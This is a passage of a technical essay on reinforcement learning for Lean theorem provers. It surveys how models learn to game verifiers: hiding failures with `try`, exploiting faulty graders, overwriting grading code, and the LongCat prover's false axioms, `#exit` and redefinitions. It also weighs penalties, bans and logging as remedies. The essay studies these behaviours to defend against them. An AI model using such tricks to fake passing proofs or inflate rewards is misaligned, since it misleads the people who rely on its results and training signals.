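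Padding, like `try`, is easy to produce and can raise the score without improving the work. The same experiments also show a drawback of giving no partial credit. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the correct decision, nearly every attempt received full marks, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. A prover on hard problems also gets little learning signal from such a reward, because nearly every attempt fails.

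Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied which verifier weaknesses do the most damage. They trained two models to add and subtract long decimals, with four attempts per problem. The verifier was correct except for one deliberate fault, such as giving full marks to any answer that contained a certain word. With an accurate verifier, the success rate reached 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. It levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

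The words had different effects because the models learned the habits that go with them. To include "Certainly", a model opened its answer with the word and then did the arithmetic much as before. To include "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measured this with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers with the trigger would get from a correct verifier. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out.

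In the made-up example, the hiding attempt had an average advantage of −0.03 under a success-only reward, so its conditional advantage is slightly negative. If a prover already used `try` often before training, the pattern that Egashira and colleagues found would suggest a more harmful outcome. The comparison is limited because their faulty verifier gave some wrong answers the same reward as right ones, whereas an error-graded reward always gives a correct proof a higher reward than a failed one. GRPO removes that difference only in groups where no attempt succeeds.

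A verifier's error rate before training is also not enough to predict how training will go. Egashira and colleagues got worse results when they accepted wrong answers close to the right one on only one side than when they accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided verifier let through fewer wrong answers at the start. When they switched between the faulty verifier and a perfect one, using the perfect one every tenth step repaired most of the damage from a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. The models usually still kept the trigger and combined it with correct arithmetic. Groups with at least one correct proof might stabilize training in Lean in a similar way, in which case `try` could become a harmless habit. Egashira and colleagues list formal reasoning among the areas in which to test their findings next.

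*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) compares two verifiers more cleanly. The task was to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, such as "trains with a red car go east". The lenient verifier checked only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a bare list of the eastbound trains would pass. The strict verifier renamed all the trains and cars before checking, so such a list would fail. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models with the same method, one on each verifier. For the model trained on the lenient verifier, a gap between its lenient and strict scores opened partway through training and kept growing, while for the other model the gap stayed near zero.

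They also tested finished models and found that the shortcut was most common on hard problems. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. About 70% of the high-effort cases came from the hardest quarter of the problems. Both this result and the calculation for groups in which every attempt fails suggest that the danger grows as real successes become scarce. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi found that a model able to overwrite the program that graded it learned to cheat most readily when honest rewards were rare.

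Not every weakness leads to exploitation. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study of a model trained on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other problems changed by only 0.20, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error does serious harm when a model can learn to trigger it, and much less when it can't. Gaps in the tests for particular problems are hard to turn into a general habit, but `try` is a single word that works on any goal, so it is more like "Certainly" than like those gaps.

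A rising reward alone doesn't show which of these things is happening. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of those accepted are wrong, then p(1 − q) of all answers are correct. If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, the reward goes up but the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 36%. The paper proves that no amount of data from the same verifier can reveal this fall, because accepted errors and correct answers look identical in the training record. Detecting it requires checking a sample of the accepted answers by other means.

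That result applies to false proofs that Lean's messages don't reveal, such as those that relied on the `apply?` bug. Hidden errors in rejected proofs are easier to detect, because the pipeline already knows whether Lean accepted each proof and can track the success rate separately from the penalties. If the average reward rises while the success rate stays flat, the model may be learning to produce fewer error messages without proving more theorems.

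## Do trained provers write proofs this way, and does it help or hurt them?

Published proofs contain many steps that do nothing, and many of them come from models not trained on graded errors. Some of the same constructs also help a prover find proofs it would otherwise miss, so their presence in a script doesn't by itself show that the model has learned to hide its failures.

### Steps that never run

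Kim and Yun printed a failed proof by STP-Lean, a prover from 2025, of a problem from the 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad. The theorem gives a lower and an upper bound on a number x. The script states each bound as an intermediate claim and then combines the two:

```lean
  exact ⟨h₈, h₉⟩
  <;> assumption
  <;> assumption
  -- seven more of the same
```

The nine chained `assumption` steps never have a goal to run on, because `exact` either closes its goal or fails. The error comes earlier, in the proof of the upper bound, where `nlinarith` (a tactic for nonlinear inequalities) fails. Deleting all nine steps would change neither the errors nor the verdict, so they are padding and don't hide an error.

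Kim and Yun's own model, which they trained from STP-Lean with tactic scores, proved the same theorem without any chained steps. On a textbook exercise the contrast runs the other way. The exercise is to show that |1 + z|² + |1 − z|² = 4 for a complex number z with |z| = 1. STP-Lean's failed attempt has no chains, while the trained model's proof ends like this:

```lean
  ring_nf
  <;> simp [h, Complex.normSq_eq_abs]
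  <;> ring_nf
```

The tactic `ring_nf` rewrites an expression in a standard form, which sometimes closes the goal. A prover that writes the whole script at once gets no feedback on whether the goal closed. If the first `ring_nf` finishes the proof and another tactic follows on its own line, Lean reports that there are no goals left and rejects the script, even though the proof was already complete. This happened to Zhai. If the tactics are chained instead, Lean skips the unnecessary ones.

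So `<;>` prevents an error when a script has extra steps after all goals are closed. But if a goal remains and the next step fails on it, the whole chain fails and Lean logs an error. `try` keeps the step from failing in either case.

Kim and Yun call these examples anecdotal, and two pairs of proofs can't show whether training made chains more or less common. They also found that the average proof length stayed stable under every version of the reward. This is evidence against a general increase in padding, although useless steps could have replaced useful ones without changing the average.

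Other chains avoid repetition. In Kim and Yun's failed attempt at a 2019 Olympiad problem, the second half of the script splits three facts, each with two alternatives, into eight cases and applies `simp_all` and `omega` to each. With bullets, this would take eight separate blocks. Lean never reached the chain, because the script has no bullets and an `omega` in the first half had already failed.

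If the chain had run and failed on several of the eight cases, Lean would probably have logged only one error, because Kim and Yun used a release candidate of Lean 4.9.0, which predates the change that made `all_goals` admit failed goals and continue. In that version, even an ordinary chain can hide how many cases failed.

*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a chain of tactics succeeds. The theorem is that no integers x and y satisfy x³ + y⁴ = 7. The prover, a 2024 version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, worked with remainders after division by 13. Cubes leave five possible remainders and fourth powers leave four, which makes twenty pairs. One line of chained tactics rules them all out, and a person would probably write it the same way.

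### What the error analyses count

FormalMATH is a benchmark of 5,560 problems that range from school olympiads to undergraduate courses. The best prover Yu and colleagues tested, Kimina-Prover, solved 16.46% of them within 32 attempts. To find out why provers fail, Yu and colleagues took 100 failed proofs from each of five provers. OpenAI's o4-mini described the faults in each proof and sorted them into categories, and human experts corrected the result. A proof could fall into several categories.

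| Prover | Misused automation | Incomplete proof | Redundant hypotheses | Trouble with inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, imitation only | 62% | 77% | 18% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after reinforcement learning | 65% | 62% | 34% | 13% |
| Goedel-Prover | 78% | 86% | 27% | 20% |
| STP | 74% | 44% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimina-Prover | 43% | 93% | 36% | 20% |

With 100 proofs per prover, each figure has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points from sampling alone. The gap between Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover in the first column is well outside that margin.

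"Misused automation" means that the model relied on a tactic such as `simp` or `linarith` where the proof needed an argument. One theorem required a nonzero number with certain properties, but the prover supplied 0 and left the rest to `simp`. Another failed proof tried to establish an inequality between sums of fractions by clearing the denominators and running `nlinarith` on the result. Clearing the denominators produces a polynomial of degree nine with about 55 terms, far more than `nlinarith` can usually handle. A person would bound each fraction separately.

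The range of 43% to 78% is therefore not a count of hidden errors, because Lean reports an error when `nlinarith` fails at the end of a chain. The "incomplete proof" category is closer to quiet failure, since it covers scripts that leave goals open or fill them with placeholders. But a goal can stay open because `try` caught a failure, `simp` stopped halfway, or the model stopped writing, and the labels don't distinguish these causes.

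In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) examined failures on 321 more advanced problems, at undergraduate and graduate level, from 13 areas of mathematics. They also found incomplete proofs and badly chosen tactics, along with references to library theorems that don't exist. Some proofs repeated a command many times without making progress.

Their example of repetition comes from the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 trained with reinforcement learning. The problem concerns an element x of a cyclic group of order 15, and the last goal is to show that x¹³ has order 3. The script applies `Eq.symm`, which swaps the two sides of an equation, at least ten times in a row. Each swap changes the goal, so a check that only tests whether a tactic changed the goal would accept every one. But two swaps restore the original goal, so detecting the loop requires comparing the goal with all the earlier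 ones. Lean's error log would not reveal the loop, since every swap succeeds.

Yuan and colleagues don't report how often such loops occur, and the model in the example dates from 2024. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model they tested in 2026, also misuses automation in their examples. On the same problem, it showed that the order of x divides 3 and isn't 1, then called `omega` to conclude that the order is 3. The conclusion is true, but it needs a fact about the divisors of 3 that `omega` can't derive.

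### Where the habits come from

Error grading can't explain most of these examples. The first DeepSeek model in the table was trained only by imitation, and 62% of its failed proofs already misused automation. After reinforcement learning based only on whether Lean accepted the proof, the share was 65%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Redundant hypotheses became more common, rising from 18% to 34%. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred samples. In a typical case from Yu and colleagues, the script runs `revert n hn h` and then `rintro n hn h`, which moves a variable and two assumptions into the goal and then back out. A success-only reward doesn't discourage this, since an accepted proof earns 1 with or without the extra steps. The comparison is imperfect, because the trained model solves more problems, so its remaining failures may come from harder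 ones, and because deciding what counts as redundant takes some judgement.

Training that rewards only success can reinforce padding, because GRPO rewards the tokens of an accepted proof, including those in steps that never ran. If padded and plain proofs succeed equally often, the reward does not discourage padding.

How a training method averages over tokens can also encourage padding. The objective that Kim and Yun used averages each proof's contribution over its own tokens. If a failed proof has 300 tokens and an advantage of −0.58, adding 100 tokens of padding cuts each token's share of the penalty by a quarter. Padding a successful proof dilutes its reward in the same way, but on hard problems failures far outnumber successes. Ji and colleagues found that their training collapsed with this kind of averaging. They blamed the weaker signal from long answers and used a method that weights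 all tokens equally. The effect was probably small in Kim and Yun's runs, since the average length barely changed.

Kim and Yun's tactic scores may do little to discourage long chains either. Each score applies to the first token of a tactic, but the model extends a chain by writing `<;>`. Lean's syntax tree starts a chain at its first tactic, so `<;>` is never the first token of a tactic and gets no score. In `<;> assumption`, for example, the score applies to `assumption`, one token after the model has extended the chain.

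Provers then learn whatever habits their training data contain. The second prover that Kim and Yun used was trained on STP's proofs, so if idle `assumption` steps are common in those proofs, it will have learned to write them too. A prover that trains repeatedly on its own accepted proofs can carry the same habits from one round to the next.

Repairing a proof can also leave padding behind. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 succeeded after reading Lean's errors, but its proof introduced intermediate claims that the final argument never used. They saw this less often when the model received no feedback. Rewards may not be needed to explain loops like the ten swaps, because language models tend to keep repeating a line that has already been repeated.

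To isolate the effect of error grading, researchers would have to train the same model twice, changing only the reward, and count constructs such as `try` and `first` in the resulting proofs. Kim and Yun's success-only and combined runs fit this design, but Kim and Yun report only success rates, rewards, entropy (how varied the model's choices are) and length, not how often the models used these constructs.

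The reward curves don't settle the question either. The average tactic score kept rising under the combined reward, but that could reflect more correct proofs rather than fewer reported errors. A tactic's score rises by at least 1.05 when a failed proof becomes a correct one, and by only 0.05 when a reported error disappears from a proof that still fails, so even a modest improvement in real success would outweigh the effect of hiding. Counting the combinators in saved samples from the two runs would be a much better test. The `apply?` proofs show that a trained prover can come to rely on a gap in its checker, but that prover was rewarded only for success.

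### Alternatives inside a proof as a search

The combinator `first` is useful to a prover that can't see the proof state. Suppose a proof has five intermediate goals, and for each one the model can produce two plausible tactics, exactly one of which works. If it picks at random, it has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, and about a 64% chance of finding at least one correct proof in 32 attempts. If it instead writes `first | a | b` at each goal, where `a` and `b` are the two tactics, it succeeds on the first attempt.

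Although the figures are invented, the advantage is real, and a success-only reward would justifiably reinforce it. In effect, the model moves some of the search from sampling, where each try requires a whole new proof, into Lean, where it takes one extra tactic call.

Some pipelines run a similar search outside the prover. *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. GPT-5.4 proposes the answer, and the system inserts it into the theorem. The system then tries five tactics in a fixed order before calling a specialized prover: `native_decide`, `simp`, `aesop` (a general search tactic), `ring` and `norm_num`, which evaluates numerical expressions.

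The list made a large difference on one benchmark and none on the other. On 75 problems from competitions held in 2026, the full system solved 18 and a version without the list solved 11. On 346 problems from PutnamBench, both versions solved 17. Many of the easier competition problems probably reduce to a calculation once the answer is filled in, and the Putnam problems rarely do.

A prover that copied this list into a single `first` would get a weaker search. Sun and colleagues accept a tactic only if Lean accepts the whole proof, but `first` would stop at a `simp` that merely changed the goal and never try `ring`, unless each alternative ended in `done`. However, a `first` inside the proof can try the alternatives on every intermediate claim, while Sun and colleagues' list works only on the theorem as a whole.

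Models that can run Lean while they work have less need for either. An agent can test several tactics, see which one closes the goal and write only that one in the final script. When Yuan and colleagues let GPT-5.4 run Lean through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, it solved 21 problems it had failed to solve without this access. Most of the agents' successful proofs were short and direct.

### The cost in checking time

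Lean spends time on each alternative that fails before trying the next, and a chain multiplies that time by the number of cases. If a script splits a goal into eight cases and tries up to four tactics on each, at two seconds per tactic, Lean can take up to 64 seconds. That is more than four times the limit Kim and Yun set for a whole proof. Their example prompt also turns off Lean's built-in limit on computation, so only the external time limit can stop a slow script.

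A tight limit might therefore teach a model to keep its lists short. Kim and Yun found that limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30, even though they cut off more proofs. They suggest that discarding slow proofs steers the model towards concise ones, which would generalize better. But a time limit discourages only padding that takes time to run, so it would do little to discourage nine `assumption` steps with no goals left, which Lean runs in almost no time.

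### The cost for repair

When a tactic fails quietly, the model also loses information it could use to correct the proof. In an example from Ji and colleagues, their model used an error message to fix a proof that an irrational number x times a nonzero rational number y is irrational. The model had called the right library theorem but supplied the fact that y is nonzero as a real number, where the theorem needed the same fact about y as a rational number. Lean's message identified the faulty argument, its type and the expected type. The model then changed one line, and Lean accepted the proof.

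With `try` around the faulty line, Lean would instead have reported an unsolved goal, that x times y is irrational, which only restates the theorem's conclusion. `first` would have hidden the useful message unless it came from the last alternative or the pipeline used a version of `first` that reports every branch. Without that message, the feedback to the model would not have shown that the proof needed only one small correction.

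On the full miniF2F test, one round of feedback raised the share of problems solved from 64.7% to 68.4%, or about nine more problems. A second and a third round added one problem each. For the stronger of Ji and colleagues' two models, the first round raised the share from 75.4% to 76.6%, and further rounds added nothing.

Part of that gain comes from having another try. Before Ji and colleagues trained it, the weaker model's score rose from 63.1% to 67.2% when the number of attempts went from 32 to 128, or about two points per doubling. A correction after every failed attempt roughly doubles the number of tries, so it might have added two points even without the messages. The messages themselves therefore account for perhaps half of the 3.7-point gain.

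Yuan and colleagues controlled for this by fixing the total number of tries, which a model could either spend entirely on fresh attempts or split between fresh attempts and revisions based on Lean's errors. Feedback raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 5.0% to 7.5%, and that of GPT-5.4 from 9.1% to 13.8%. Both models solved about 50% more problems, which is stronger evidence that the error messages help. Sun and colleagues saw a smaller benefit. Without repair, their system lost only two of the 18 competition problems and one of the 17 Putnam problems it had solved, even though disabling repair also reduced the number of tries.

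Yuan and colleagues found that feedback worked best on local mistakes in syntax and elaboration. Once the models had fixed those, the remaining failures were often unsolved goals or misapplied theorems, which feedback did not reliably help them fix. `try` hides many elaboration errors, such as a reference to a library theorem that doesn't exist, and leaves an unsolved goal in their place, so it replaces an error that models are good at fixing with one they often can't fix. It can't hide a syntax error, because Lean stops reading the script before any tactic runs.

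However, an unsolved-goals message is sometimes more useful than the error it replaces. When `linarith` fails, it reports that it found no contradiction, whether the proof is missing one simple fact or the claim is false. The goals that remain after everything else has succeeded can show which part of the proof is difficult.

Yu and colleagues report another attempt at x³ + y⁴ = 7 that illustrates this. The prover followed a written solution that used remainders after division by 7 instead of 13. They attribute the failure to facts that the script never supplied to `omega`, but the plan can't work. When x and y are both multiples of 7, x³ + y⁴ and 7 both leave remainder 0, so these remainders can't rule out a solution.

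Cubes leave three possible remainders after division by 7 and fourth powers leave four, so there are twelve pairs. If a script set up all twelve cases correctly and ran `all_goals try omega`, Lean would close the ten impossible cases and display the other two in a single unsolved-goals error. In one of those two, both remainders are 0, and a model could infer from it that the proof needs a different divisor. A flat script would stop at the first case that `omega` couldn't close, and the model might next look for a stronger tactic to prove something false.

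Neither kind of message is certain to help. GPT-5.4's log for the group theory problem contained three errors: a misused library theorem, a word that Lean couldn't parse, and an unsolved goal that only repeated the theorem's conclusion. None of them pointed to the mathematical mistake, which was that the script had derived x² = 1 in one case where the argument needed x³ = 1.

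## Should a reward penalize these patterns?

The most direct remedy would be to keep grading failed proofs by their errors and reduce the reward whenever a script contains `try` or a similar combinator. If the deduction is larger than the penalty the model avoids by hiding errors, hiding them lowers its reward. The model would also receive more of Lean's messages when it repairs a proof, and its accepted proofs might be easier to read.

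Penalizing caught failures has different effects on accepted and rejected proofs. In an accepted proof, a caught failure doesn't affect correctness, because the kernel has checked the finished term, which contains no trace of the failed attempts. The remaining reasons to penalize it are readability, checking time and the proof's quality as later training data. In a rejected proof under an error-graded reward, a caught failure distorts the score, and a penalty might correct that.

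GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a tiny deduction from an accepted proof can have a large effect. Suppose all four attempts at an easy problem succeed, and one loses 0.01 for using `first`. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, so the proof with `first` gets an advantage of −1.73. A wrong proof among three correct ones would get the same advantage under a success-only reward. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantage of the proof with `first` would be only −0.0075.

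Adding the deduction to a success-only reward causes a similar problem when every attempt fails. Four failures that would all have scored 0 might now score 0, 0, 0 and −0.01, so the model learns a style rule from a problem it can't solve. Hiding errors didn't raise the score under that reward, so there was no incentive for the deduction to correct. A penalty makes the most sense for failed proofs under an error-graded reward.

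### Banning tactics by name

Several pipelines from 2025 and 2026 ban named constructs to stop fake proofs rather than hidden errors. *LeanTree* (2025) describes a proof-search tool that bans `apply?` by default because leaving it in a final proof amounts to leaving a `sorry`. Users can turn it back on for searching. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) uses an instruction instead of a ban. A model that summarizes earlier attempts for the prover gets a list of cheats, including `sorry`, `native_decide` and new axioms. If the prover tried one, the model must write in the summary, in neutral terms, that it did not work, so that the prover doesn't try it again.

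Meituan's LongCat team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, had to add such a check in the middle of training. The model could write its own commands and definitions around the theorem, and the reward checked only that the file compiled and the theorem's statement was unchanged. Around step 80, the pass rate shot up. The model had learned tricks such as adding a false axiom, redefining a term from the problem, or using `#exit` to make Lean ignore the rest of the file. The team identified nine patterns of this kind, wrote a parser to detect them in the code's syntax tree, and resumed training from step 80 with the new check in the reward. They then compared 1,024 proofs from each version of the model:

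| Checks passed | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Also keeps the theorem's statement | 999 | 702 |
| Also passes the syntax-tree check | 286 | 499 |

The repaired reward led to many more valid proofs, but 203 of the 702 proofs that passed the older checks still failed the new one. The model had trained for only 16 steps since the repair, so some of its earlier behavior may have remained. Such a check can also reject honest proofs. For example, one of the nine patterns is new notation, which people often define to make a long proof readable.

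None of the nine patterns is an error-catching combinator such as `try`. `try` can't make Lean accept an unfinished proof, so a team worried about fake proofs has little reason to ban it.

A list of banned tactics works well when using a listed tactic is itself the problem. Yang and colleagues combined a linter for banned tactics with an inspection of axioms in ProofGate. A search for `native_decide` would have found the same 11 Kimina proofs as the stricter axiom test, but a list containing only `sorry` would have missed the `apply?` proofs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes running `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled, instead of relying on searching the source code for `sorry`. The audit found no hidden `sorry` in the accepted proofs of two of the three provers tested.

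Lists also reflect judgements about what counts as cheating. An example in the LongCat paper uses `native_decide` to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24, which is true and easy to prove in other ways.

An axiom check can back up a ban on `sorry`, but nothing similar exists for `try`. A rejected proof has no finished term to inspect, and an accepted one contains no record of caught failures. A ban on combinators therefore has to examine the script, where a model can write the same thing in several ways:

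```lean
  try omega
  first | omega | skip
  repeat omega
```

On a goal that `omega` can't prove, all three lines do nothing and log no error. If the model can write commands before the theorem, it can also give the first line a new name:

```lean
macro "finish_arith" : tactic => `(tactic| try omega)
```

The LongCat check would catch this macro because new macros are among its nine patterns. A simple text search for `try` would miss uses of `finish_arith` elsewhere in the script. If the search ignored word boundaries, it would also flag `symmetry`, which ends in `try`.

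Another option is to disable tactics inside Lean. Fan and DeDeo (2026), in *Ablation and the Meno*, did this to study how an AI system proves theorems under restrictions. They consider a complete ban on a proof strategy "likely impossible" and aimed only to make some routes harder. When they withheld tactics that rely on the axiom of choice, the system still proved all three test theorems, and many of its proofs resembled those it wrote without the restriction.

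One five-level classification puts `first`, `repeat` and `all_goals` at the lowest level, as basic control flow, and lets more advanced tactics use tactics from lower levels. Disabling `try` everywhere would break `rw`, which relies on it. A ban would therefore need an exception for library tactics, and a model could then look for library tactics that catch errors for it.

An allowlist is harder to evade. *Nazrin* (2026) proposes a small set of "atomic" tactics for a prover that works one step at a time. An atomic tactic can't take arbitrarily long arguments, which rules out `simp` with its list of lemmas and would also rule out `try`, since `try` can contain a whole script. The set is still enough to prove any theorem Lean can prove, so a prover doesn't strictly need combinators. But without them and `simp`, it would often have to write much longer proofs. The restriction may suit a search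 program better than a model that writes the whole script at once.

### Charging for combinators and no-ops

A fixed penalty per combinator is milder than a ban. In the earlier example with five goals, guessing a tactic for each goal succeeds once in 32 attempts on average, while `first | a | b` always succeeds. Suppose each `first` lowers the reward by c, even in an accepted proof. Using `first` for all five goals then earns 1 − 5c, while guessing earns about 0.03 on average, so `first` remains worthwhile until c reaches about 0.19. A moderate penalty would therefore still allow this useful search, but it would also penalize the chain that rules out twenty pairs of remainders in one line, although nothing in that chain fails.

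A fixed penalty per combinator has a different problem on failed proofs. A model can reduce its errors without using any combinators by not attempting the goals. The table shows three failed attempts at the earlier three-part theorem about a and b, with a penalty of 0.1 per error and an optional penalty of 0.15 per combinator. Each attempt begins with the `refine` line that splits the theorem into three goals.

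| After `refine` | Goals proved | Errors | Score | Score with combinator cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `· omega`, three times | 1 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| `any_goals omega` | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The penalty makes the `any_goals` script score lower than the bulleted one, as intended. But the script that stops after `refine` now has the highest score, although it proves nothing. Raising the penalty wouldn't help, because that script contains no combinators.

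Penalizing no-ops targets the caught failure instead of the construct that catches it, so the penalty applies whether the model writes `try`, `repeat` or a macro. Lean's linters can already flag many steps that do nothing. But legitimate proofs can contain no-ops too. Someone who writes `all_goals try simp` may know that `simp` will help with only some of the goals, and a penalty for each unchanged goal would count against a sensible line.

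A model could avoid the charge by making a useless change:

```lean
  first | omega | have : True := trivial
```

If `omega` fails, this line adds the trivial fact `True` to the assumptions. This changes the proof state, so the step is not a no-op, but it brings the goal no closer to a proof. The script that stops after `refine` would also avoid the penalty, because splitting the goal changes the state. Rewarding progress on goals is a stricter version of the same idea, but in Ji and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for closing goals in successful proofs didn't help.

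### Charging for length

The evidence on length is better, though it comes from accepted proofs. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) attributes bloated proofs to rewards that depend only on correctness. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, is 4,357 lines long and has about 16 times as many characters as the informal proof.

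Gu and colleagues trained a separate 7B model to shorten finished proofs, rather than penalizing the prover for length. The reward was the share of the original proof that the model removed, or 0 if Lean rejected the shortened proof, so the model could not gain by deleting a necessary step. They trained it with a form of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

On miniF2F, the reinforcement-learning model shortened proofs by an average of 63.6% in one attempt, compared with 49.0% for a version fine-tuned on its own best shortenings. With the best of 32 attempts, though, the reinforcement-learning model was slightly behind (70.9% versus 72.3%), and on PutnamBench it fell further behind (21.1% versus 26.3%). Gu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's attempts. The same loss would hurt a prover, which often needs many different attempts to find one proof.

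Shorter proofs may also be better training data. A model that Gu and colleagues fine-tuned on shortened proofs scored about 2% higher on miniF2F than one fine-tuned on the originals. This supports cleaning up accepted proofs before training on them, which doesn't require changing the prover's reward.

A length penalty would do little to discourage `try`. The miniF2F proofs in Gu and colleagues' test averaged 334 tokens, so one extra `try` would add about 0.3% to the length. The penalty could even encourage hiding errors if it applied to failed proofs, since `any_goals omega` is shorter than three bullets, and a proof that stops early is even shorter.

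A model can also shorten a proof by making Lean do more work. Some of the shortened proofs were much slower, usually because a brute-force check of many cases had replaced a longer but faster argument. When Gu and colleagues selected proofs by heartbeats, a count of the work Lean does, these slow proofs disappeared. The number of miniF2F proofs that ran over 50% faster than the original rose from 56 to 81 out of 194, and the proofs were only slightly longer.

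### Limiting the checking time

A time limit penalizes failed alternatives only to the extent that they slow Lean down. When Kim and Yun compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds per proof, 15 seconds gave the best overall balance and 5 the worst. In their setup, the model writes only Lean code, without reasoning in words. They expect this to favor shorter proofs especially strongly, because longer scripts take more time to check and contain more mistakes.

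That explanation is plausible, but the limit also changed the scoring of failed proofs, because a timeout scored 0 instead of receiving a penalty. A faulty proof that takes 20 seconds to check is penalized under a 30-second limit but not under a 15-second one. The experiment can't separate the effect of this change from that of a preference for shorter proofs. A tighter limit also isn't always better, as the earlier comparison of 60 and 13 seconds on another prover showed.

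A time limit punishes correct proofs that need a long calculation or a large case split. Under Kim and Yun's scoring, a model could also avoid the penalty on a hopeless proof by adding a loop that never ends. Giving timeouts the same score as other failures would remove that incentive. Limiting heartbeats instead of seconds would make the result depend less on how busy the server is.

### Giving every failed proof the same score

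Developers can avoid all these penalties by using a success-only reward, like the one in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which doesn't grade failures. Rewriting a failed proof to produce fewer errors then has no effect on its reward. Combinators affect the reward only if they make success more or less likely, so the model can keep the ones that help it find proofs. Developers also don't need to list banned tactics or set a penalty for each one.

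The drawback is that a group of attempts with no successes gives the model no training signal. Larger groups help if the model succeeds occasionally. *Leanabell-Prover* describes sampling 32 proofs per theorem. At a success rate of 2%, a group of four fails completely about 92% of the time, and a group of 32 about 52% of the time. At 0.1%, even a group of 32 fails completely about 97% of the time, despite using eight times as many attempts as a group of four. On problems the model never solves, only some form of partial credit can provide a signal.

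The value of that signal depends on how well errors measure progress. The closest evidence is Kim and Yun's equal-penalty experiment, which suggested that the position of the first error added little on miniF2F. The model still received a penalty when all its attempts failed, so the experiment didn't quite test a success-only reward. Kim and Yun also acknowledge that their fixed scores are somewhat sensitive to the model and dataset.

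The LongCat model's sudden rise in pass rate shows that a success-only reward still needs a reliable definition of success. Error counts can also affect training outside the reward. When every attempt at a problem fails, the LongCat team's training-data pipeline picks the proof with the fewest errors and has the model repair it. For the three-part theorem, it would pick `any_goals omega` over the bullets, even though the bullets produce more informative messages. If the failed first draft then becomes part of a training example, the model may learn to imitate it.

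Supporters of penalties need to show, over several training runs, that a model trained with an error-graded reward and a penalty proves more theorems than one trained with a success-only reward on the same computing budget. They should count goals the model never attempted as well as combinators, because a drop in the use of `try` could mean the model has started giving up early. Supporters of a success-only reward need to show that training with it doesn't leave solvable problems unsolved. One test would be to take problems that the starting model fails in all 32 attempts, train a copy of the model with each reward, and count how many of those problems each copy then solves.

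## Can proofs be re-measured or rewritten so that hiding errors earns nothing?

A penalty punishes the model for distorting the error report but doesn't change how the report is produced. A pipeline could instead change what it measures, so that two scripts that prove the same goals get the same score. It could record the errors that combinators catch, rewrite every script into a standard form before scoring it, or ignore errors and count the goals each script closes.

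GRPO divides score differences by the standard deviation, which magnifies even a tiny difference between attempts when all of them fail. A correction that removes 99% of the reward for hiding errors could therefore leave the whole incentive in place. A proof has to score exactly the same whether its errors are hidden or visible, unless the pipeline rounds the scores or stops dividing by the standard deviation.

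### Recording errors when Lean catches them

Massot (2024), in *Tactic combinator showing all errors*, asked whether Lean had a version of `first` that showed the error from every alternative. It didn't, but Kyle Miller posted one within two hours, called `first'`. Given `first' | a | b`, it works like this:

1. Lean runs `a` with error recovery off.
2. If `a` throws an exception, Lean keeps the exception, restores the proof state and runs `b`.
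3. If `b` succeeds, Lean discards the exception from `a`.
4. If `b` also fails, Lean logs the exception from `a` at the position of `a`, then throws the one from `b`.

With three alternatives, this code loses the middle error. Thomas Murrills explained that the last two alternatives log the second error and throw the third, but the surrounding catch restores an earlier message log, which erases the second error. Murrills posted a version that merges the exceptions so that none disappears. It logs four errors for three failures, one for each tactic and a final one that lists them all, so a reward that counted messages would still miscount the failures.

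`first'` was meant for a person repairing a proof and is not strict enough for a reward. At step 3, Lean discards the exception from `a` because `b` succeeded. The last alternative in a `try` always succeeds, so a `try` built on `first'` would hide the same errors as the current one. A scorer has to record each exception when Lean catches it. The record would be lost if it were kept in the message log, because the catch restores the log along with the proof state, but it would survive in a separate file.

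Turning the recovery flag back on inside combinators wouldn't work either, because `first` needs it off to notice that a bullet has failed.

A complete record would also contain many exceptions that aren't the model's fault. `rw` uses `try` internally, so an ordinary rewrite that leaves a goal open would count as a caught failure. Miller suggested giving Lean an "interactive" mode, separate from the recovery flag, in which tactics log errors even when something catches them. Tactics that run other tactics internally would switch the mode off. A scorer could likewise record only exceptions caught by combinators in the model's own script.

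Even then, counting recorded exceptions penalizes honest search. Suppose a failed proof has five goals and runs `first | a | b` on each. On four of them `a` fails and `b` works, and on the last both fail, so the scorer records six exceptions. A bulleted script that tries one wrong tactic on each goal proves nothing but gets a better score, because it produces only five errors. The scorer could ignore exceptions on goals that the script later closes, but it would then be tracking which goals closed, and the exceptions would add little to that.

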